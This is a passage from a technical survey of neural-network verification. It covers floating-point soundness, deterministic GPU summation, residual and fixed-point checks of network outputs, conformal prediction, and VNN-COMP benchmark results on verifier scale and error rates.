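To find the allowances, the method follows the largest possible rounding error D through the network:

D after a layer = α · (D before it) + β.

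Here α is roughly the most that the layer can stretch a vector, and β is the rounding error that the layer adds, which grows with the size of the values in the layer. The method also checks that nothing can overflow. Before deployment, a user can run a 64-bit copy of the network to measure the actual error and value sizes. These measurements give smaller allowances that are still proved.

The table shows the share of test inputs certified for 32-bit networks. HIGGS is a particle-physics task with 500,000 test cases, and the two EMNIST tasks involve handwritten characters.

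| Task | Exact arithmetic | 32-bit, worst-case allowance | 32-bit, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| Particle collisions (HIGGS) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

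The loss on photographs is large because rounding errors grow with the inputs, and the inputs for photographs are larger relative to the permitted change. A colour photograph has three values for each pixel, or 3,072 input values in total, compared with 784 for a character image. The size of the network does not explain the loss, since the 62-class character network has the same hidden layers and loses only about one percentage point.

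The method rejected every certificate that Murray's searches had shown to be false. It certified nothing at the usual ε on the networks with the added constants. Checking an input takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. Computing the stretch factors for the photograph network took 20 seconds, compared with tens of hours in exact fractions, because Murray uses 64-bit arithmetic and adds a proved bound on the error.

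The main alternative, the verifier ERAN, accounts for rounding in each product separately. Even in a configuration that favoured it by undercounting 32-bit rounding, ERAN kept only 1% to 70% of its exact-arithmetic results on four of the five image tasks. Murray's method kept at least 98% on four tasks and 77% on the photographs.

Neither tool certified anything in 16-bit arithmetic. Murray's theory also requires activations that involve no rounding, which excludes tanh and therefore most physics-informed networks. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory, but the program that applies it is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

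### Encoding every rounding step

A verifier can also model each rounded operation, so that its result applies to the program that runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tests general software verifiers on this task, using a collection of neural networks written as ordinary code. Murray notes that the largest network has 170,000 parameters and that the verifiers solve few of the problems. FMIPVerify combines intervals with mixed-integer programming and has results for images of only 7 × 7 pixels. For now, the approach suits small networks, such as those on microcontrollers.

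Integer arithmetic avoids the problem more simply. Sums of integers are the same in any order unless they overflow, so a network with integer weights and activations can match its mathematical description exactly. The designer has to convert the network to coarser numbers, which may make it less accurate, and then certify the converted version. The conversion would be hard for a PINN with a residual of 10⁻¹³, but may be acceptable for a controller.

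### Fixing the order of additions

Szász and colleagues point out that bound propagation becomes practically sound if it follows the program's exact order of operations, precision and rounding rules. This requires that the program always use the same order and that the user know it. They do not offer a practically sound verifier.

NVIDIA does not publish the order in which its matrix library, cuBLAS, adds numbers. Yang and colleagues worked it out with much the same trick as the backdoored networks. They put 1,024, −1,024 and a very small number at chosen positions in a sum of zeros. The small number is lost to rounding if it is added to one of the large numbers before they cancel, and otherwise survives. By moving the large pair to different positions, they found, for example, that cuBLAS splits one sum of 576 terms into three parts of 192. They then wrote their own version, which matched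 cuBLAS bit for bit on every matrix shape they tested, except where cuBLAS had a bug.

The bug drops terms from some very long sums, an error that no allowance for rounding would cover. For example, when a sum has 8,648 products that all equal 1, the library returns 8,640 on some cards. The bug affected 60 of 110,813 random matrix shapes, and PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication does not reach the faulty code.

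Earlier work found that fixing the order of additions reduced matrix-multiplication speed by about 20%. Yang and colleagues changed a compiler to enforce one order, and 19 of 27 test programs ran within 10% of their unrestricted speed, although on one card the slowest reached only 57%. They also wrote a checker that determines whether two compiled programs must give identical bits. In tests on 51,152 compiled versions, it never wrongly identified programs as equal, though it sometimes failed to recognise equal programs. The checker analyses NVIDIA's intermediate code, but the software that then translates this code for the card can reorder additions. A driver update can therefore change the results, so a user who relies on a fixed order also has to keep the same driver version.

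### Proving the compiled program

The last step is to prove that the code on the graphics card computes what the theorem describes. In *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness*, Koska, Koska and Koska (2026) modelled NVIDIA's intermediate code in Lean, including how threads share memory. They proved several small programs correct, including matrix multiplication and the attention step of a language model. A proof of this kind would rule out missing terms like those in cuBLAS, but it takes a lot of work. Koska and colleagues needed 34,034 lines of proof for programs totalling 454 instructions. Their model treats floats as exact real numbers, so the proofs don't cover rounding. They also wrote the code by hand instead of taking it from a compiler. *LARK (2026)*, a system for proving AI-written graphics-card programs correct in Lean, also assumes exact arithmetic.

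Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) include rounding in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*. A language model writes a graphics-card program for a standard operation, and Lean checks that its 32-bit results equal those of a reference defined in TorchLean. With the better of two models, all 30 programs passed this check, and 22 also passed a separate check for memory errors and conflicts between threads. One early version returned −0 where the reference returns +0, a difference that does not exist for real numbers. The order of summation is part of the reference, so this approach does not verify programs that add in a different order for speed. The proofs also apply to a sequential translation of each program, and they treat the exponential as an unknown function that the program and the reference compute identically.

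*Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* covers the steps from the mathematics to the compiler's input. It generates the code for a network's derivatives from the same data structure that its proofs use, so there is no second description that could stop matching the first. The compiler that turns this code into a working program must still be assumed correct.

Verification tools are more developed for ordinary processors. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a machine-checked proof that it preserves a program's meaning, including its floating-point arithmetic. A small ReLU controller written as a plain C loop and compiled with CompCert would add its products in a known order, and a verifier with outward rounding could follow that order exactly. A tanh network would still need a proved bound on the error of the library function that computes tanh.

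## Checking each answer instead of the network

A certificate for a network has to cover every input in a region and the arithmetic of the machine that runs the network. A user who only wants reliable answers can often leave the network uncertified and test each answer as it arrives, as Dovelos did for the electrode. It then doesn't matter in what order a graphics card adds numbers, or whether its matrix library has a bug, because the user is testing the output itself.

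### Testing one answer

Many methods for differential equations lead to a linear system Au = b, where A and b are known and u may have millions of entries. If a network proposes a solution û, computing the residual b − Aû takes one matrix-vector product. For a full matrix with 10,000 rows, that is 100 million multiplications, while solving the system by elimination takes about 330 billion. Matrices from meshes are mostly zeros, which makes both tasks faster, but computing the residual still takes only about as long as one step of an iterative solver, which may need hundreds of steps.

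A system with two unknowns shows how the residual limits the error:

4u₁ + u₂ = 1,

u₁ + 3u₂ = 2.

Suppose the network returns û = (0.1, 0.6). The left-hand sides are then 1.0 and 1.9, so the residual is (0, 0.1). Let e = u − û, where u is the true solution, and let E be the larger of |e₁| and |e₂|. Subtracting the equations for û from those for u gives 4e₁ + e₂ = 0 and e₁ + 3e₂ = 0.1. If E = |e₁|, the left-hand side of the first equation has absolute value at least 4E − E = 3E. If E = |e₂|, the left-hand side of the second has absolute value at least 3E − E = 2E. In both cases 2E is at most 0.1, so no entry of û is wrong by more than 0.05. The exact solution is (1/11, 7/11), or about (0.091, 0.636), so the actual error is about 0.036. A user who can tolerate an error of 0.05 accepts the answer, while one who needs 0.01 passes the problem to a classical solver.

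The argument works whenever the diagonal entry in each row outweighs the others combined. Other matrices need a different bound on how much A⁻¹ can magnify a residual, just as a differential equation needs a stability estimate. The bound matters, as this system shows:

u₁ + u₂ = 2,

u₁ + 1.0001u₂ = 2.0001.

The solution is (1, 1). The answer (2, 0) has a residual of only 0.0001, yet both entries are wrong by 1. A program that checked only the size of the residual would accept this answer. Here A⁻¹ can magnify a residual by a factor of 20,001, so the error bound is 2.0, which is large enough to show that the answer may be far off. Finding the factor can take as much work as solving the system, but if the same matrix serves many right-hand sides, the user computes it only once.

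The test has to allow for its own rounding errors, since the residual is a difference between nearly equal numbers. This is much easier than tracking rounding errors through a whole network, because the test is one short calculation that the user can run with outward rounding.

When an answer fails the test, the solver has to run as well. Suppose the solver takes 100 seconds, the network and the test together take 2, and one answer in ten fails. The average is then 12 seconds per problem, but a problem whose answer fails takes 102. This is fine for a study that runs thousands of simulations overnight but may be unacceptable for a controller with a deadline.

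### Networks inside a solver

An answer that fails the test may still be a good starting guess for a solver. *NOWS* (Eshaghi, Anitescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural operator to supply the starting guess for conjugate gradients and GMRES, two standard methods that improve an approximate solution step by step until the residual is below a chosen tolerance. The solver and its stopping test stay the same, so a poor guess slows the solver but doesn't make the result less accurate.

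Across the test problems, the number of steps fell by a factor of two to ten and the running time by 25% to 90%. One test used 2,000 new Poisson problems, on grids from 64 × 64 to 512 × 512. The times include running the network but not training it or generating its training data, so the method saves time overall only for someone who solves many problems of the same kind.

Eshaghi and colleagues also found that the relative saving can shrink when the tolerance is strict. For example, if a solver needs 20 steps to reduce the residual tenfold, it takes 80 steps to get from a residual of 1 to 10⁻⁴ and 200 steps to get to 10⁻¹⁰. Starting from a guess with a residual of 0.01 saves 40 steps in both cases, which is half of the 80 steps but a fifth of the 200.

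A network can also serve as a preconditioner, a fast approximate inverse of A that the solver applies at every step. *Neural operator preconditioning from mixed dataset for the Helmholtz equations* (2026) does this for ultrasound that passes through the skull. At each step, the network turns the current search direction into a correction. The solver is a variant of GMRES that allows the preconditioner to change from step to step. It multiplies the correction by A, then chooses the combination of all corrections so far that makes the residual smallest. A bad correction can waste a step, but it can't make the residual larger. *When can a neural operator replace a coarse solve?* (2026) notes that the final accuracy of such a method depends on the discretisation and the tolerance, not on the network. A useless network could still stall the solver, so a program should limit the number of steps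 and keep an ordinary preconditioner as a fallback.

Networks are less good at refining an answer that is already close. *IV-Net* (2026) reports using a network to improve the output of a conjugate-gradient solver. The network reduced a 10% error to under 3%, but a 0.9% error only to 0.8%. Using such a network as a preconditioner is difficult partly because it was trained on typical right-hand sides of the original equation, while the residuals inside a solver follow a different distribution.

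### When the solver itself can fail

The conjugate gradient method converges from any starting guess on the systems it is designed for, but Newton's method, the usual choice for nonlinear equations, is not guaranteed to. Newton's method replaces the equation with a linear approximation at the current guess, solves that, and repeats.

The equation x² = 0.0001 has two solutions, 0.01 and −0.01. Suppose we want 0.01. Newton's method reaches it in a few steps from a guess that is 0.015 too high, but goes to −0.01 from a guess that is 0.015 too low. The residual test accepts −0.01 because it also solves the equation. An error of 0.015 in either direction would be harmless for x² = 1, whose solutions are far apart.

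Power grids behave similarly near voltage collapse, the load beyond which the power-flow equations have no solution. *Newton's Lantern* (Bose, Hilmarsson and Suri, 2026) studies networks that supply starting guesses for solving these equations with Newton's method. Most such networks are trained to minimise the distance between the guess and the solution. Bose and colleagues prove a lower limit on the number of Newton steps that depends much more on the direction of this error than on its size. When they changed only the direction of the error on a 14-bus grid, the number of steps changed as the theory predicts. Close to collapse, the region from which Newton's method converges becomes very small, and networks trained only on lightly loaded grids gave guesses outside it.

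Further training on heavily loaded cases restored convergence. Newton's Lantern rewards the network for guesses that lead to fewer steps. On grids of 118, 500 and 2,000 buses, it converged in every test case and had the lowest average number of steps.

A residual test checks only the equations included in it. Newton's method for power flow balances the power at each bus but ignores the limits on the generators. In the tests in *FMOPF* (2026), Newton's method from the standard starting point never gave a result within those limits on any of the grids. A test for the power-flow benchmark described earlier would therefore have to check all four of its constraints, which takes very little computing for a single answer.

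Reported speed gains need checking too. *WARP* (2026) found that the optimiser in pandapower, a widely used grid program, replaced most supplied starting points with its own without warning. With a workaround, the optimiser took 28.7% fewer steps, but this apparent gain did not depend on which of two networks supplied the guess. The workaround ran Newton's method first, which reached the same point from both networks' guesses, and the optimiser started from there. The answers passed the solver's own tests throughout, which is probably why the fault was easy to miss.

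### Proving that a true solution is nearby

A small residual does not even show that a nonlinear equation has a solution. The equation x² + 0.0001 = 0 has no real solution, yet x = 0 has a residual of 0.0001. To prove existence, mathematicians use a fixed-point argument that starts from an approximate solution, which a network can supply.

Write the equation as F(x) = 0, let x̄ be the approximate solution, and let A be an approximate inverse of the derivative F′(x̄). The map

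T(x) = x − A·F(x)

is close to a step of Newton's method, and it leaves x unchanged exactly when F(x) = 0. If T sends every point within a distance r of x̄ to another such point, and always brings points closer together by at least some fixed factor, then exactly one point in that ball stays where it is. That point is a true solution. *Computer-Assisted Proofs of Gap Solitons in Bose-Einstein Condensates* (2025) reduces the task to three numbers that a computer can bound:

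- Y, an upper bound on the size of A·F(x̄), which is how far T moves x̄ itself;
- Z₁, an upper bound on the size of 1 − A·F′(x̄), which measures how imperfect the inverse is;
- Z₂, an upper bound on how fast A·F′(x) changes as x moves away from x̄.

The proof is complete if some r satisfies

Y + Z₁r + Z₂r²/2 ≤ r and Z₁ + Z₂r < 1.

For F(x) = x² − 2 and x̄ = 1.4, the derivative at x̄ is 2.8, and A = 0.36 is close to its inverse. Then Y = 0.36 × 0.04 = 0.0144, Z₁ = |1 − 0.36 × 2.8| = 0.008, and Z₂ = 0.36 × 2 = 0.72. With r = 0.015, the left side of the first condition is about 0.0146, which is less than 0.015, and the second condition holds easily. So F(x) = 0 has exactly one solution between 1.385 and 1.415. The solution is √2, about 1.4142, but the proof doesn't require knowing this.

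For a differential equation, the unknown x is a function. A common approach writes x as an infinite series and keeps finitely many terms as the approximation x̄. Interval arithmetic bounds the part of the calculation with finitely many coefficients, and estimates derived by hand bound the rest. According to *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof In Analysis* (2026), the founding example is arguably Oscar Lanford's 1982 proof that a fixed point exists in the theory of chaos.

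The conditions also show why such proofs can require very high precision. Suppose the residual is ε, A can magnify a function by a factor M, and the second derivative of F is at most 1. Then Y is at most Mε and Z₂ is at most M. If Z₁ is negligible, a suitable r exists when 2M²ε < 1. For M = 1,000, a residual below 5 × 10⁻⁷ is enough, but for M = 1,000,000 it must be below 5 × 10⁻¹³, which is close to the limit of ordinary 64-bit arithmetic.

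Shavit, Wang and Buckmaster (2026), in *Rigorously Certified Neural-Network Computation of Nonlinear Water Waves at Near-Machine Precision*, carried out the first part of this programme for steep waves shaped by both gravity and surface tension. They trained small networks, each with three hidden layers of 30 neurons, to satisfy the wave equation without any data, then trained further networks to correct the remaining error. Converting the result to a series of 150 cosine terms and refining it with Newton's method reduced the largest sampled residual from about 10⁻⁷ to about 10⁻¹⁴. The proof certifies this series and does not involve the networks. It uses interval arithmetic to show that the series' residual is at most 1.78 × 10⁻¹³ everywhere.

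Lean checked the deductions from the interval bounds to this theorem, but took the bounds themselves as inputs. Shavit and colleagues state that they have not proved that an exact wave exists near their series. A proof would require bounds on the inverse of the linearised equation and on the nonlinear remainder, which correspond to A, Z₁ and Z₂ above.

### Fluids that blow up

The best-known use of networks in this kind of mathematics concerns singularities, in which a smooth flow develops an infinite velocity or gradient in finite time. *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, looks for singularities that keep the same shape as they shrink. Zooming in at the right rate turns such a singularity into a fixed profile, so the problem is to find the profile and the rate together. An unstable singularity forms only if the starting flow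 is exactly right, so it is very hard to find by simulating the flow forward in time, but a PINN can search for the profile directly.

The table gives the largest residuals on a dense grid of points. They are measurements, not proved bounds.

| Equation | Solutions | Largest residual, order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba-Córdoba-Fontelos, a one-dimensional model of fluid motion | stable and first unstable | 10⁻¹³ |
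| The same | second unstable | 10⁻⁷ |
| Flow through a porous material | stable and three unstable | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Boussinesq equations with a boundary, which closely resemble the Euler equations for an ideal fluid | stable and three unstable | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

The networks had at most tens of thousands of weights, so the researchers could train them with an accurate method that would be far too slow for large ones. For the one-dimensional model, a second network trained on the first one's remaining error reduced the residual by five orders of magnitude. *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025) later reached similar precision on harder unstable solutions.

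In September 2025, the proof for the first unstable solution of the one-dimensional model was still in preparation. Chen and Hou had already completed a computer-assisted proof for the stable singularity with a boundary. The new unstable solutions for porous media and the Boussinesq equations had been found numerically but had no proofs.

A PINN can also find the wrong solution. Ganeshram and colleagues had to add constraints when searching for their Euler candidate because PINNs often converged to a trivial solution, according to *Stable Singularity of the Euler Equations on R³ without forcing* (2026), a post on the blog Anima on AI. In September, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called the result a promising candidate, but noted that the missing stability proof might take enormous effort.

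On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluids with viscosity, can develop a singularity when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof and that Lean has checked it. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) explains that the result covers two of the Clay Mathematics Institute's four versions of the problem.

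*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes two proofs that followed on 20 November. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu proved that the Euler equations can blow up without any outside force, and Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for Navier-Stokes. Both proofs have Lean versions, and AI systems did much of the work. For Navier-Stokes, Alpöge and Buckmaster used the method described above, building an approximate solution numerically and then proving that an exact one lies nearby.

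That proof also depends on a numerical input. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Lean code, about 600,000 lines long, assumes that a particular numerical profile exists. As of 21 November, the researchers had published only a digital fingerprint of the profile, promising to release the profile itself soon, and had not published a separate interval-arithmetic check. Anyone could therefore check the deduction in Lean, but could not repeat the calculation it starts from, so that calculation was part of the trusted base.

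### Conformal prediction

Some networks, such as the one that estimates how long a bearing will last, have no equation to check their answers against. Conformal prediction gives each answer a range that is guaranteed to contain the true value with a stated probability. It requires only some cases with known outcomes that were not used in training.

Suppose engineers run 99 bearings until they wear out. They compute the error of the network's estimate for each one and sort the errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 120 hours, they report every later estimate with a range of plus or minus 120 hours. The range has at least a 90% chance of containing the true life of a new bearing.

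The guarantee assumes that the new bearing and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. With probability 90% its rank is 90 or lower, which makes it no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99. Ties can only raise this probability. For n known cases and a permitted failure rate α, the rule is to take the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

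This works for a network of any size or accuracy, although an inaccurate one gets a wide range. It also compares the network with real bearings, so it accounts for errors in the underlying model, which a certificate does not. However, about one answer in ten may fall outside its range, and there is no limit on how far outside.

The 90% is also an average over all inputs. If the range covers 92% of ordinary cases but only 52% of a rare type that makes up 5% of the total, the overall figure is still 90%. The rare type may be the one that matters, such as a bearing with an unusual fault.

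When conditions change, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a surrogate uses the straight line x − 1/8 to approximate x², and all the known cases have x spread evenly between 0 and 1. With many such cases, the 90% range is about ±0.123. For every x above 1, the error is larger than 0.125, so the range never contains the true value. At x = 2 the error is 2.125. The method doesn't warn the user, because the range has the same width everywhere. Engineers can recalibrate with cases from the new conditions, but they have to wait for the outcomes. Exchangeability is also a problem for weather and climate records, because each day resembles the next and the climate changes. The residual test for a linear system avoids this problem because its error bound holds for any right-hand side, including ones unlike the training data.

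### Which to choose

Checking each answer makes sense when a test with a proved error bound is much faster than solving the problem, and when there is time to run a solver if the test fails. Linear systems and power flow often meet both conditions. The network can then be any size, and retraining it does not invalidate the error bound.

Certifying the network once is better when a failed check would come too late. A drone controller could check at each moment whether its next action lowers the Lyapunov function, which takes one evaluation instead of a proof about every state. But if the check fails, the drone needs another safe action immediately, and there may not be one. A certificate proves in advance that the check will not fail. Certificates are also necessary for properties that cannot be checked from a single answer, such as monotonicity.

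Computing time alone is rarely a reason to choose a certificate. If certifying a network takes three days and testing an answer takes a millisecond, the network has to produce about 260 million answers before the certificate saves any time. If there is no equation to test answers against and no useful property that a verifier can prove, conformal prediction may be the only one of these options left, provided that new cases resemble the old ones.

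A certified network still needs one check while it runs, to confirm that each input lies in the certified region. For the 14-bus grid, the program has to compare each of the 22 demands with its limits before using the network's answer, and call a conventional solver if any demand is outside its limits.

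## How large a network can be certified, and at what cost

Verifiers can prove or disprove some claims about a network with 138 million parameters (weights and biases), but they fail on many claims about networks less than a thousandth that size. The best public evidence comes from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition whose organisers run every verifier on rented machines of equal cost.

### The 2025 competition

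The 2025 ranking included seven verifiers and used 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The regular benchmarks contained 2,699 claims, and the time limits for all the claims in a benchmark could total at most six hours. Kaulen and colleagues report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of the regular claims, or 95%, by either proving the claim or finding a counterexample.

α,β-CROWN solved 95% of the claims partly because many were easy. One benchmark supplied 1,080 of the 2,699 claims, all concerning two sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all of these and 92% of the rest.

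The table shows how little the results depend on the number of parameters. It includes some of the extended benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Power flow | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 63 of 69 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
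| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

The vision transformers and CIFAR-100 classifiers look especially hard partly because their proposers left out claims that a basic method could prove. Even so, the transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, and each colour value may change by at most 1/255 of its range.

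### Why the number of parameters misleads

The number of inputs that vary matters more than the size of the network. Suppose a verifier can settle a claim after cutting the range of every input into ten pieces. This makes 100 boxes for 2 inputs, a million for 6, and 10²⁰ for 20. At a million boxes per second, 6 inputs take one second and 20 inputs take over three million years. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs.

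The width of the region matters just as much. Suppose the bounds for the 14-bus power grid, which has 22 demands, are tight enough on any box 1% wide in each demand. A region 1% wide then needs one box, a region 2% wide needs 2²², or about four million, and a region 10% wide needs 10²². Splitting neurons instead of inputs often avoids this growth, but a wider region also makes more neurons unstable.

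The competition's claims about large networks often cover only narrow input regions. Some of the VGG-16 claims let only a single pixel change. In another benchmark, MetaRoom, a classifier with up to 7.4 million parameters has to recognise an object while a robot's camera moves. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 claims, but they only cover movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, so a proof doesn't apply to a camera that shakes by a centimetre.

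Depth makes bounds looser. If each layer widened the bounds by an unnecessary factor of 1.5, they would be about 58 times too wide after 10 layers and about 3,300 times too wide after 20. Tighter methods slow this growth but rarely stop it.

Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that neurons whose ReLUs were always on or always off become unstable, without changing the network's outputs. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 171 of the 220 claims in a benchmark built this way, and the next-best verifier solved 77.

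### The distance to scientific models

A weather network takes in the state of the whole atmosphere. A grid with one point per degree of latitude and longitude has 64,800 points, so ten quantities at each point make 648,000 inputs. This is only about four times as many as VGG-16 has, but a useful claim about the weather must cover realistic changes in nearly all of them at once. The competition's largest input has 1.2 million numbers, in an aerospace benchmark with six claims. Verifiers refuted all six in both years, so this benchmark provides no example of a proved claim at that input size.

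Forecasting also multiplies the depth. A network that predicts the weather six hours ahead has to run 168 times to reach six weeks, and the bounds have to pass through all 168 runs. Since the atmosphere is chaotic, even perfect bounds would soon become too wide to be useful.

Neural operators vary more in their number of inputs. One that takes a whole field on a 512 × 512 grid, the largest size in the NOWS tests, has 262,144 inputs. The electrode operator from the previous section has only two, so a verifier could cut its input region into boxes, provided it could also bound the operator's layers.

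An interatomic potential is a network that predicts the energy of a group of atoms, and the forces on them, from their positions. A hundred atoms have 300 coordinates. If the network adds up one term per atom, and each term depends only on the positions of 20 neighbours, a verifier could study a single term with 60 inputs. The result would apply to any number of atoms, but a space with 60 dimensions is still far too large to divide into boxes.

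By comparison, the partial differential equations for which Mukherjee and colleagues certified an error bound had only two inputs each. The power-flow networks are the largest of the competition's scientific models that have a demanding specification. They are useful in practice, but their inputs stay close to a known operating point.

### How often the answers are wrong

The competition results are answers from verifiers, mostly without certificates, and some are wrong. The organisers mark an answer wrong if a valid counterexample contradicts it, or if the verifier reports a counterexample but cannot supply a valid one.

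In 2025, the organisers found that a counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another because the machines rounded differently. They therefore scored the results under two rules. The strict rule accepts a counterexample only if it violates the property on the organisers' machine, and the tolerant rule also accepts one that misses by up to 10⁻⁶. The table's 2025 "solved" column uses the strict rule. The table also adds the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues.

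| Verifier | Solved 2025 (of 2,699) | Wrong, strict rule | Wrong, tolerant rule | Solved 2026 (of 3,373) | Wrong 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 17 | 2,637 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 | 2,679 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 20 | 1,776 | 1 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 | 1,991 | 0 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 437 | 559 | 2 |

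The tolerant rule exposes more wrong answers because it accepts more counterexamples, each of which can contradict a supposed proof. Under the strict rule, NNV received credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples on the 200 CIFAR-100 claims. These add up to 219, so at least 19 claims counted as both true and false. Under the tolerant rule, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong. Those proofs probably came from conformal prediction, which NNV can use for larger networks.

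SobolBox can report that a property holds without proving it. It samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if the outputs it found rule out a violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Even so, it came second on the power-flow benchmark in 2025, with 54 claims reported as true and no detected errors. Many of those answers may well be right, but they were scored the same way as proofs.

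Benchmarks with known answers are a better test. SoundnessBench contains networks with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. In 2025, all 50 of its claims were false. α,β-CROWN, whose developers also built the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 but reported 12 false claims as proved, and CORA found none and reported 18 as proved. The strict rule penalised none of these false proofs, while the tolerant rule apparently caught them all, since it raised NeuralSAT's total by exactly 12 and CORA's by 18.

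A second benchmark of this kind turns 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, into networks. SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers on it in 2025. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, took the opposite approach to SoundnessBench and constructed claims they knew to be true. They found a programming error and several problems with numerical tolerances in widely used verifiers.

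### What changed in 2026

The 2026 competition, whose results came out in July, ranked 13 verifiers on 3,373 regular claims. α,β-CROWN won again and solved 94% of the claims. This was slightly less than in 2025, but the regular benchmarks now included the vision transformers, the power-flow networks and VGG-16. Many benchmarks also had new claims, so the drop does not measure progress.

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are a better measure of long-term progress. Proofs about them originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 claims with a limit of 116 seconds per claim. Simple methods can also solve many claims. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, solved 46% of the regular claims. It tries a quick attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits a problem into cases.

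The organisers also changed the rule for counterexamples. The input must now lie exactly inside the permitted region, and the organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the verifier still gets its points, but the example does not count against another verifier's proof. Two verifiers can therefore still get credit for opposite answers when a claim is very close to the boundary.

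This change may explain why NeuralSAT and nnenum gave so many wrong answers, since a counterexample even slightly outside the region would now count as wrong. On the sentence classifiers, where neither verifier had made an error in 2025, NeuralSAT gave 86 wrong answers and nnenum gave 54. The newcomer Agate gave 955 wrong answers, and its developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer in the two years was on SoundnessBench, which by then mixed true and false claims.

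On the vision transformer benchmark, a verifier called ACT reported proofs of all 200 claims, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT received full points because nobody found a counterexample. But the benchmark's proposers had removed the claims that a strong attack could refute, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. A program that reported every claim as proved would have received the same score. ACT may have a much better method for transformers, but its ten wrong answers on other benchmarks are a reason for caution.

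With certificates, anyone could settle the question by running a checker. The organisers of both competitions have a longer-term goal of requiring verifiers to supply a proof whenever they report that no counterexample exists.

### What certificates would add to the cost

A certificate needs evidence for every case in the verifier's search. Wizwand's leaderboard *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP* lists 142 million cases for α,β-CROWN on a drone-stability benchmark with 40 claims. Even at 100 bytes per case, the evidence would take up 14 gigabytes.

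A newer technique, Clip-and-Verify, cuts away the parts of a case that the bounds have already settled. Wizwand lists 5.3 million cases with it, a 96% reduction, although the running time fell by only 27%. The number of cases matters more for certificates than the running time, so the technique could be more valuable there than the speedup suggests. But the certificate would also have to justify each cut.

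The proved checker in Imandra took four to five times as long to check the proofs as the verifier took to find them. The time limits for the 2026 regular claims add up to 132 hours, so if checking takes five times as long, it could last almost four weeks. Minimising the proofs or using a faster checker would reduce this time.

Operations without a proved bounding rule are also an obstacle to certification. A transformer needs rules for exponentials, division and products of two varying quantities. Some operations, including some in TorchLean, have only an interval rule, which gives looser bounds and so leads to more cases to check.

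Users often ask many related questions about one network, such as how large a region can be before a property fails. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* describes a verifier that saves work on such questions by recording the combinations of neuron states it finds impossible and reusing them in later searches. NeuralSAT reuses such combinations within a single search. A combination that no input in a region can produce is also impossible in any part of that region. In principle, a certificate could prove once that a combination is impossible and refer to that proof many times.

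### Training networks that are easier to certify

Certified training includes the verifier's bounds in the training loss, which favours weights that allow tight bounds. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way for a 2026 benchmark and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. "Certified" in the table means the network classifies the image correctly and no permitted change to the image can alter the answer.

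| Images | Permitted change | Network | Correct | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
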